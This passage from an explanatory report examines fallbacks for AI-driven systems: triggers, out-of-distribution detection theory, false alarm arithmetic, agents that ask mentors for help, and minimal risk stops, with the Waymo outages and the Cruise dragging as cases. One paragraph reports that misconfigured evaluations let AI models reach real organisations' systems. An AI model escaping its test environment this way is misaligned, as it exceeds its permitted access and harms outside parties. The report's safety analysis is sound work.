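Improvisation therefore has its own list of requirements: information, time, materials, and someone who can operate a crane. Its advantage is that people see the damage before they choose what to do. A procedure written in advance might have told the crew to share the third reactor's supply, and they would have had to judge whether to follow it. Staff at Fukushima Daini have since obtained licences to operate diggers and cranes, and they regularly practise clearing rubble. This preparation is fixed, but it gives them more ways to respond to an event nobody has planned for.

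### When the system is faster than the people

Masuda's crew had more than two days to improvise, but the delivery vehicle, travelling at 25 metres per second, crosses the 41-metre gap to the car in front in 1.6 seconds. No one can work out a new response in that time, so the value of improvisation depends on whether something else can stabilise the situation first.

Fixed equipment gave operators time to think at Fukushima Daini. Steam-driven pumps kept water on the fuel at first, and operators then switched to other installed pumps and sprayed water into the containments to slow the rise in pressure. A fast AI system would similarly need an automatic fallback that gives people time to think. A software agent, for example, might suspend all its calls to outside tools. Suspension works if nothing gets worse in the meantime, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient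 records may leave doctors with neither the old version nor the new one.

People can also act before an emergency. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. This gives engineers a regular chance to revise the model, though an unexpected event can still cause harm within one period. Bloomfield and Rushby consider resilience an important strategy where some failures are acceptable and people can learn from them. They do not think it applies directly where harm would be irreversible or too serious for society to accept, but they suggest using its methods there to detect early warnings and near misses.

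An AI system might instead improvise by itself, at its own speed, but engineers would then lose the main advantage of a simple fallback: knowing what it will do and being able to verify it in advance. The Simplex architecture compromises by letting the AI system try anything from which a verified controller could still recover. This allows inventive responses to a blocked road or a failed sensor, but it is unreliable on the spilled cargo because the cargo, like ice on a wing, makes the calculated set of recoverable states wrong.

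## Will an unlisted condition be noticed?

A verified backup can protect the delivery vehicle only after a trigger starts it. Designers can choose among three kinds of trigger, but each may respond to the spilled cargo too late or not at all.

### Three kinds of trigger

An **input check**, or out-of-distribution detection, compares sensor data with the data used to train the system. It can flag a condition nobody has listed, such as foam across the lane, while the vehicle is some distance away. But it cannot detect a condition that leaves the sensor data looking ordinary, as a clear film on dark asphalt may.

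A **prediction check**, such as ModelPlex, compares each new measurement with the value a model predicted. It cannot detect a condition that has not yet changed a predicted quantity, or one that affects only quantities the model leaves out.

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that what a learned world model leaves out depends partly on its design. Some models, such as the game-playing system MuZero, predict only what helps in planning towards a goal, so they may drop facts that matter for safety. Others generate realistic video of the future but get the physics wrong. In one hypothetical case, a robot's internal state loses the position of an obstacle hidden from view, and the model predicts a clear path. A prediction check would not catch the error while the obstacle stays hidden, because nothing in the camera image contradicts the prediction.

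A vehicle can also cause harm when all its predictions are correct. Ma and colleagues describe a slightly assertive merge that causes no collision but sets off a chain of braking among other drivers. If the vehicle's model covers only the nearest vehicles, every measurement may match its predictions.

A **function check** measures whether the vehicle can still do the things its safety depends on, such as braking at 0.6 g or keeping a safe distance. Like the symptom-based procedures at nuclear plants, it works without a diagnosis. It cannot detect a condition that does harm without weakening a function the designers chose to measure. It can also respond late, since it may detect that the distance is too short only after the vehicle no longer has room to stop.

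The table applies the three checks to invented variants of the spill.

| Condition | Input check | Prediction check | Function check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White foam, good grip | alarm, though the foam is harmless | no alarm | no alarm |
| Clear, slippery film while the vehicle cruises | no alarm | no alarm | alarm only if the vehicle tests its brakes |
| Clear, slippery film while the vehicle brakes | no alarm | alarm, perhaps too late | alarm, perhaps too late |
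| Clear, flammable liquid, good grip | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

A gas sensor might detect the flammable liquid, but only designers who had thought of flammable vapour would fit one.

Designers can also fail to check an assumption they know about. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach the systems of real organisations. Such an evaluation is safe only if the models cannot get out of the test environment. Engineers can test this before each run by trying to open an outside connection, without having to guess which setting might be wrong.

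### When a detector can be learned

Input checks are attractive because they can give the earliest warning, but engineers have to build them from ordinary data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible in principle. In their setting, a learning algorithm receives examples of familiar inputs. Later, a fraction α of the inputs comes from a second distribution that it has never seen. Leaving aside the further task of classifying the familiar inputs, the detector's error rate is

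R = (1 − α) × F + α × M

where F is the share of familiar inputs that cause a false alarm and M is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible worlds if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes close to the lowest achievable error in every one of them.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is generally not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a camera sees a dark patch on every stretch of road with a spill and, because of shadows, on 1 per cent of ordinary stretches. If half of all stretches had spills, the best detector would raise an alarm at every patch and be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If only 1 stretch in 10,000 had a spill, that detector would be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, while a detector that ignored patches would be wrong only 0.01 per cent of the time.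 The best choice depends on how common spills are, which cannot be learned from ordinary examples.

Detection can fail even if the two kinds of input never overlap, because a finite set of examples does not show where the familiar inputs end. Fang and colleagues proved this for certain families of detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves one of their conjectures and shows that detection may remain impossible even when the algorithm can choose any detector and collect any number of examples before it stops.

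*GradPCA* (2025) includes a related theorem that, for any detector and any distribution of familiar inputs, there is a distribution of unfamiliar inputs on which the detector does no better than guessing. One such distribution contains only unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts, so the detector misses all of them.

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect if there is a gap between them and familiar ones. Suppose engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. Their detector can then accept an input if it lies within τ of some training example, and raise an alarm otherwise. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because none is that close to a training example, and false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and that engineers who also know a limit on the size of the familiar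 region can calculate in advance how many examples they need. They obtain other positive results for distributions that do not overlap, for instance when one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

This helps explain why detectors often do well on standard benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images may show different subjects in a different style. For a spill, however, engineers can only assume the gap exists, because nobody has seen the inputs. A film can be thinner and clearer than any they tested, and its image can be arbitrarily close to one of dry asphalt.

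Changing the alarm threshold does not remove the difficulty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to a measure that needs no threshold, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. They proved impossibility theorems for this measure too, and they advise against expecting any single algorithm to work everywhere.

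### Tests on images and text

Most detectors reuse a classifier trained for another purpose. Some raise an alarm when no class scores clearly higher than the others. Others compare the classifier's features, the internal numbers it computes from an image, with those of the training images, and raise an alarm when the two are far apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither signal shows whether an input is unfamiliar.

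Researchers tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set each detector's alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of familiar images caused a false alarm. Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average, compared with the 95 per cent that random alarms at the same rate would have missed.

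The results for text were worse. A language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96.3 per cent of the time. At the same 5 per cent false alarm rate, the detectors missed over 95 per cent of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and over 92 per cent from another, which is close to random guessing. SNLI contains the same kind of question about different sentences, so the model may have answered many of the missed examples correctly, in which case missing them did no harm. *GradPCA* argues that detectors should look for inputs on which the model is likely to fail, and the detectors might do better if they were tested on that.

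Li and colleagues attribute many misses to the features a classifier learns. They trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The detector ranked a dog as less familiar than a familiar image in only 53.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier was not trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

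A larger model helps, up to a point. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real designer would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. With their largest model and a difficult set of unfamiliar images, even this classifier wrongly ranked more than 5 per cent of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, and the practical detectors did worse.

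Another remedy is to show the system some unfamiliar examples in training. Li and colleagues taught a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". They then tested it on kinds of object they had left out of training. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An unlisted condition is also absent from training, but engineers cannot test the system on it beforehand, so they cannot know whether it resembles their examples.

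Such training can also make the system worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about a broad sample of unfamiliar images. It got better at detecting unfamiliar images on most benchmarks, though not for handwritten digits, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 per cent. The equivalent for a vehicle would be detecting strange objects better but making more mistakes in ordinary rain.

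These experiments show that a good score on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of how a system will do on another kind. For an unlisted condition, such scores are the only evidence the experiments provide. They do not measure how often a vehicle would miss a spill, because they mostly use single photographs, while a vehicle has several sensors and sees the road for some time.

### Fewer than one real alarm in a hundred

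Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose a dangerous unlisted condition occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, and a monitor detects it 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other trips. In a million trips:

- The condition occurs on 100 trips, and the monitor detects it on 95 of them.
- It does not occur on the other 999,900 trips, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 9,999 of them.

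Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 per cent) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 1 trip in 10,500.

Published tests usually measure the false alarm rate per image, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms over a trip. A monitor that checks the road once per second makes 1,800 checks in half an hour. For no more than 1 per cent of such trips to have a false alarm, the rate would have to be about one in 180,000 checks or lower, assuming that errors are independent. At the 5 per cent rate that Li and colleagues used, the monitor would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

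A second monitor can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it is equally accurate, and the vehicle responds only when both raise an alarm. Together they would catch about 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. Two programs that use the same camera would do much worse, because the same shadow could mislead both. Combining a camera with a brake test works better, since a shadow does not affect braking.

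Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on the response. A response that always prevents the accident is worthwhile if the accident would do more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless response (9,999 divided by 95). Widening the gap to the vehicle ahead easily meets this standard if the accident would be serious. An emergency stop on a motorway may not, because it can itself cause a serious accident.

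Designers can therefore match the response to the strength of the evidence. A doubtful camera image might make the vehicle slow down a little and test its brakes, and only a failed brake test would make it stop. This works for the slippery film if the first monitor reacts to it, or if the vehicle also tests its brakes regularly. It also keeps drivers from learning to ignore a monitor that is wrong 99 times in 100.

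### Asking for help

An alarm can also prompt a system to ask someone what to do. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a learning system that asks for help can avoid disasters nobody has described to it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that seeks rewards and has a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. The agent holds many models of the world and weights them by how plausible they are in light of its experience. At each step it does the following:

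1. It takes the most plausible models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a level β, for example 0.95.
2. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn in the worst of these models, and prefers the plan with the best worst case.
3. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using a world model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their weights. If the estimate beats its own worst case by a random margin, or if the worst case of every plan is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

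For any event that has never happened, the proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world. This copy is a model in the agent's collection that behaves exactly like the true world until the event occurs and gives no reward from then on. Before the event occurs, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true model, so the copy keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the copy. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or lets the mentor decide. Nobody has to name the event, because the collection contains a copy for every event in a very broad class.

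The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the weight of the true model at the start. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 gives a probability of at least 90 per cent, but a β of 0.999 gives a lower limit of zero, which is no assurance at all. Designers do not know c for an event they have not thought of, so they cannot tell whether their β is high enough. Some β is high enough for each event, but the theorem does not help them find it.

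Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include the true environment. Including every model that a computer could run within generous limits would make this plausible, but it would also make the agent's calculations intractable. They offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. They assume very little about how the mentor behaves, but concluding that a catastrophe probably won't happen also requires trusting the mentor not to cause one. Over time the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

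The theorem applies to harmless events as well as disasters, so a sufficiently pessimistic delivery vehicle would hesitate before both its first crash and its first trip down a new street. The theorem also covers only events that are determined by the agent's past observations and its next action. It doesn't cover driving onto a clear film if everything the vehicle has observed would be the same on a dry road.

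*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity instead of the collection of world models. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate over many steps.

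Their first result is negative. In general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Their positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are not fatal. And the mentor's advice must carry over between similar situations, which they write as

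loss ≤ L × distance

If the agent uses the mentor's action from another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is assumed to fall by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. For example, if L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.2 apart, the chance falls by at most 0.02. Under these assumptions, and in some cases a further one about how unpredictable the inputs can be, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

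Plaut and colleagues compare the agent only with the mentor, so the mentor does not have to be perfect. This is a serious limitation in the case of the clear film, because their mentor chooses an action from the same input as the agent. If the film changes nothing in that input, the mentor would drive on too, and the agent would match the mentor's performance and crash. A human supervisor helps more if she has information the vehicle lacks, such as a phone call from the driver who lost the cargo.

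*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, in an environment that is never reset and where some actions have permanent effects. The agent can eventually do nearly as well as the mentor while rarely asking for help, but the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If a situation has n features, the bound on the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step therefore takes 64 times as many steps with two features, and about four million times as many with ten.

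The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. A surgical robot might hold still while a surgeon looks at an unusual scan, but the delivery vehicle keeps moving, so it needs something safe to do while it waits.

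## Is stopping safe? Minimal risk conditions in automated driving

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it usually stops. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition (MRC) and the driving that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Stopping is an attractive general defence because a stationary vehicle can do little damage by itself, whatever made it stop. But other traffic may still hit it or need to get past.

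### Triggers, manoeuvres and who performs them

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, current edition 2021) defines both the operational design domain (ODD) and the minimal risk condition (MRC). The purpose of an MRC is to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition mentions only the risk of a crash, so a vehicle that blocks an ambulance can satisfy it. At level 3 of J3016's automation levels, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over and bring the vehicle to an MRC. At levels 4 and 5, the system must reach an MRC itself.

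ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, gives three examples of events that can start one: part of the vehicle or its driving system fails, the vehicle risks leaving its operational design domain (ODD), or a level 3 user ignores a request to take over. The manoeuvre is a last resort, and once it has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. The vehicle should stop in the safest achievable way rather than the quickest, and may break traffic rules to do so.

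ISO does not specify how a vehicle should detect trouble or decide to begin the manoeuvre, because trouble has many possible causes and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 causes in *Automated vehicles*, from flash ice to violent passengers. One of their three categories covers causes the designers did not consider, including combinations of events "beyond imagination". The vehicle can respond to all of these causes in the same few ways.

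ISO divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. Proposed guidance for new United Nations rules also mentions leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation.

| Manoeuvre | What the vehicle must still be able to do | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | brake and stay stable | in or near its lane |
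| In-lane stop | brake and follow its lane | in its lane |
| Shoulder stop | also find a free stretch of shoulder and steer onto it safely | beside the traffic |
| Drive to a safe place | keep driving, perhaps for several minutes | at an exit, in a car park or at a depot |

Manoeuvres further down the table generally leave the vehicle in a better place, but they require more of its abilities. If the driving system is too damaged to perform any of them, a separate vehicle function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. ISO calls this a failure mitigation strategy.

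The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Some systems covered by the rules need a person as a fallback, and others do not. If that person is absent or fails to respond, the vehicle must stop by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. The UN calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition", which implies that the risk is lower but not necessarily the lowest possible. Under the proposed guidance, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach this state, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The regulation will apply to every party to the underlying agreement that does not object or opt out, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

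The European Commission (2022) set rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Kröger and Brettin examined what these and other rules require after a vehicle has stopped. Under the EU rules, a vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after a self-check or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO always requires a person to take part in restarting. German rules require a remote operator to check the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes for its return to traffic, and Swiss rules are similar. If the system cannot move the vehicle by itself, the Swiss rules allow only a driver at the scene to move it.

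A vehicle can therefore stop without a diagnosis, but somebody has to diagnose the problem before the vehicle can start again. This is easy if the cause was heavy rain that has ended. If the cause was an unlisted condition, the operator may not know what to look for, and much of her information comes from the vehicle that just failed to handle that condition.

### Why a minimal risk can be unacceptable

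An MRC is the least risky state that the vehicle can reach, but every state it can reach may be dangerous. Suppose the delivery vehicle detects the spilled cargo, brakes gently and stops in its motorway lane, near the far end of the film. A driver behind notices it from 150 metres away, travelling at 25 metres per second, and takes a second to react. On a dry road she could brake at 0.6 g and stop after about 78 metres. The film that made the vehicle stop also limits her braking to 0.1 g, so she hits the stationary vehicle at about 70 km/h.

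Kröger and Brettin describe an operator who must choose between leaving a vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. A damaged vehicle may swerve into the next lane on its way to the shoulder, or the operator's connection may fail halfway. Even a fully working vehicle can surprise other drivers when it pulls away after standing still for some time. Kröger and Brettin suggest that designers shrink the ODD so that a vehicle drives only where it could also stop acceptably. This resembles the earlier proposal that remotely operated vehicles drive only where they could stop without their operator.

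*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) starts from the safety case, the argument that a vehicle is safe enough to use. Engineers can limit this argument to the operational design domain (ODD) only if the vehicle has a way of staying inside the ODD whenever it operates, and the minimal risk condition (MRC) is one such way. Gyllenhammar and colleagues want a hierarchy of MRCs because a vehicle can lose its abilities in many ways. One that has lost a rear camera might still drive slowly to the next exit, while one that can no longer steer may have to stop where it is. If only one MRC were allowed, designers would have to choose one that works for the worst damage, and every vehicle with a minor fault would stop in its lane.

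According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, Gyllenhammar and colleagues rank these conditions by how restrictive they are. Whether one is acceptable depends on how often vehicles perform the manoeuvre, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. A simple way to combine these quantities is

expected collisions = f × r × T

where f is the number of stops per million kilometres, r is the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the stopped one, and T is the average number of minutes until it moves again.

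As an invented example, suppose there are 10 stops per million kilometres and each lasts 20 minutes. If the chance of being hit is 1 in 1,000 per minute in a motorway lane and 1 in 100,000 on the shoulder, lane stops lead to 0.2 collisions per million kilometres and shoulder stops to 0.002. If the acceptable limit were 0.01, a designer could meet it by having vehicles stop on the shoulder, by making lane stops twenty times rarer, or by ensuring that someone clears each vehicle from the lane within a minute.

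### A floor for the stopped state

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks J3016 should set a minimum standard for where a vehicle stops. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he distinguishes the attainable minimal risk condition (MRC) from the expected MRC. The attainable MRC is the best state the vehicle can reach given everything that is wrong, including faults in its automated driving system. The expected MRC takes into account the surroundings and faults in the rest of the vehicle, but not faults in the automated driving system.

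| Event | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | in the lane | in the lane | no |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | in the lane | in the lane | no |
| A collision with a deer destroys vital sensors | in the lane | on the shoulder | yes |

The minimum standard follows from the expected minimal risk condition (MRC). A vehicle should stop outside any active lane unless its mechanical condition or the surroundings prevent it. Falling short of this standard does not necessarily mean that the system was badly designed, since every system can fail, but Smith wants people to call it a failure.

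His main argument concerns the line between levels 3 and 4. If an MRC is whatever state a system can manage under the circumstances, any system that can stop will always reach one. A carmaker could then sell a feature that only stops in its own lane and call it level 4. If an MRC had to meet a minimum standard, a carmaker that called a feature level 4 would be promising that it can reliably get out of traffic without a person's help. The carmaker also could not lower that standard by leaving out a backup power supply.

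Smith concedes that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a vehicle built without controls for a human driver. Another difficulty is that the floor measures whether the driving system performed its function, not whether the result is safe. If the spilled cargo blocks the way to the shoulder, a delivery vehicle that stops in the oily lane meets the floor even if the driver behind hits it.

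The 2021 edition of J3016 does not include the floor. In December 2025, Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he had been pushing for the floor for four years, and that the term "minimal risk condition" might soon become "mitigated risk condition", a change he regretted. The new name would make the standard consistent with the UN rules but would not settle where a vehicle may stop.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

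Smith was writing about a power cut that had stopped hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco. A fire at a PG&E substation had left about 30 per cent of the city without electricity, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

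Waymo and the city agree on much of what happened but emphasise different parts. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived together and formed a backlog, so cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Waymo then suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

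At a public hearing on 2 March 2026, the city's officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The two counts are not equivalent, because one car could stop several times.

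SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and that emergency crews moved at least two of the vehicles. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor says he asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and admitted that it had communicated badly. Its representatives would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

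Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can reconstruct the queue, but a made-up example shows how one can grow. Suppose a company's remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5, so most cars get an answer almost immediately. During an outage, 30 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 600 cars after an hour. A car that requests help then will wait 30 minutes. In the formula for stopped vehicles, T has risen from seconds to 30 minutes without any change in the cars.

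The queue may also cause further delays. Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. He had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning such requests in the wider industry, and speculated that this might have contributed to Waymo's jams. He also noted that the cars would have had no remote help if mobile communications had failed.

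Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That description is fair, but it should not reassure designers, because when a car stops and asks for help, its safety depends partly on the company's staffing.

Dark traffic lights were a listed condition, since Waymo had programmed its cars to deal with them. But a single car's ODD describes the road, the weather and the traffic around it, and usually has no attribute for how many cars of the same fleet are requesting help. Other drivers can steer around one robotaxi waiting at an intersection, but hundreds waiting at once can close the streets that ambulances, tow trucks and the other robotaxis need. Stopping can therefore be safe for one vehicle and unsafe for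 a fleet. Kröger and Brettin limit their study to private cars and warn that a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles.

The rules for MRCs may not apply to many of these stops. ISO does not count a temporary pause as an MRM if the system can still perform the driving task, so a car that waits at a dark traffic light for a remote worker's answer might still be "driving". Smith argues that level 3 may be the right classification for a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, because it needs a person to get it out of the way.

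### What Waymo changed, and the Fourth of July

After the outage, Waymo changed its software so the company can tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that cars then cross dark intersections without asking a remote worker. The company also trained its hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo to work with city agencies on plans for major emergencies, with support from a federal grant.

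The fleet-wide message removes the cause of the December queue, but it does so by adding power cuts to the list of conditions the cars are designed to handle. It also replaces some of the risk of stopping with risk from driving, since the remote workers' confirmations presumably caught some mistakes. Smith and Matt Wansley, another legal scholar, want broader preparation, with developers and local officials planning for lost communications, overwhelmed remote workers and roads blocked by automated vehicles, whatever the emergency. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

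In a different emergency, on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked intersections as more than 100,000 people tried to go home after watching fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) adds that dozens of cars stalled in the gridlock and several ran out of charge, so crews had to tow them away. At least two cars drove over lit fireworks, and one of these caught fire.

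A crowd caused the trouble this time, so a message about dark traffic lights would not have solved it. A car in an MRC can normally still move later, but the empty batteries show that it can lose that option while waiting in a long traffic jam.

By then Waymo's fleet had grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. A large fleet will encounter an event that is rare for one car many times a year, and in a crowded city many of its cars may encounter it at once. A federal regulator wrote in a July letter that "[e]mergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" a term companies often use for unusual situations.

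### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

The December stops caused harm because the cars stayed where they were, but in an earlier accident in San Francisco, a car caused harm by trying to reach a better place to stop.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

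Cruise commissioned two investigations and published both reports in January 2024. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which studied the technical causes, found that the software had misjudged where the woman was at the moment of impact and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by moving out of traffic. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

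The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with the authorities and criticised the company's leaders for failing to tell officials plainly about the dragging. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one.

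The pull-over was meant to make the car safer after a collision. But to choose it, the software had to determine what the car had hit and where, using the same perception system that had just lost track of the woman. A runtime monitor or a fail-safe trajectory based on that system would also have failed to account for her.

The accident also complicates the case for Smith's floor, because a rule that favours getting out of the lane gives designers a reason to make cars move after something has gone wrong. In his example of the deer, the system detects that it has lost its sensors, so it stops in the lane and fails harmlessly. The sensors on Cruise's car were working, but the car misinterpreted their data. It therefore had no such warning and did what the floor would normally require.

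Designers can reduce this conflict by requiring stronger evidence for moving than for standing still. After any impact, a car could remain stationary until an independent sensor, or a person looking through the cameras, has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. Waiting does little harm on a quiet city street, but on a motorway every minute of it adds risk. If a storm or an earthquake causes many small collisions at once, the requests for confirmation will form a queue like the one in December.

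### What stopping has prevented

The same Cruise accident also supports the case for stopping. The car had already stopped, and it would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed there. The recall in effect replaced a more complex manoeuvre with standing still, which requires a car to know very little about its surroundings.

The city's list of harms from the blackout also gives some support for stopping, because it consists of delays and obstruction rather than collisions. A car that enters a dark intersection at the wrong moment can kill someone within seconds, whereas a stopped car usually leaves time for a person to intervene. Someone retrieved the car by hand in about one in 25 of the nearly 1,600 long stops. But for a patient in cardiac arrest, 40 minutes without an ambulance could be as deadly as a crash.

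Waymo says that its cars cause 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The company's figure covers everything the cars do, including careful driving, so it does not measure how much the stops contribute. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving, but also disrupt emergency crews and have had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

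Kröger and Brettin analysed the manoeuvre itself in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. For each of five possible triggers, such as a failure of the vehicle's power supply, they asked a series of yes-or-no questions about what could happen next. In most of the scenarios, the vehicle could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. This method is useful for finding gaps in a design, but it relies on a small group's judgement of imagined events and covers only events the group could name.

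Better evidence would require a record of every stop, including its location, its duration and an estimate of what would have happened if the vehicle had continued. Regulators have not asked for all of this. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft UN rules, points out that manufacturers would not have to report an MRC reached in an unsafe location, or conflicts that occur while the vehicle is standing there. The regulation does not define "unsafe location". A manufacturer could therefore report few failures to reach an MRC while its vehicles regularly stopped in unsafe places.

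Current evidence supports stopping as a way to prevent a crash in the next few seconds. The evidence that stopping is safe is much weaker for the minutes that follow, when the outcome depends on where the vehicle stopped, the other vehicles and how soon help arrives.

### A stopped state for a software agent

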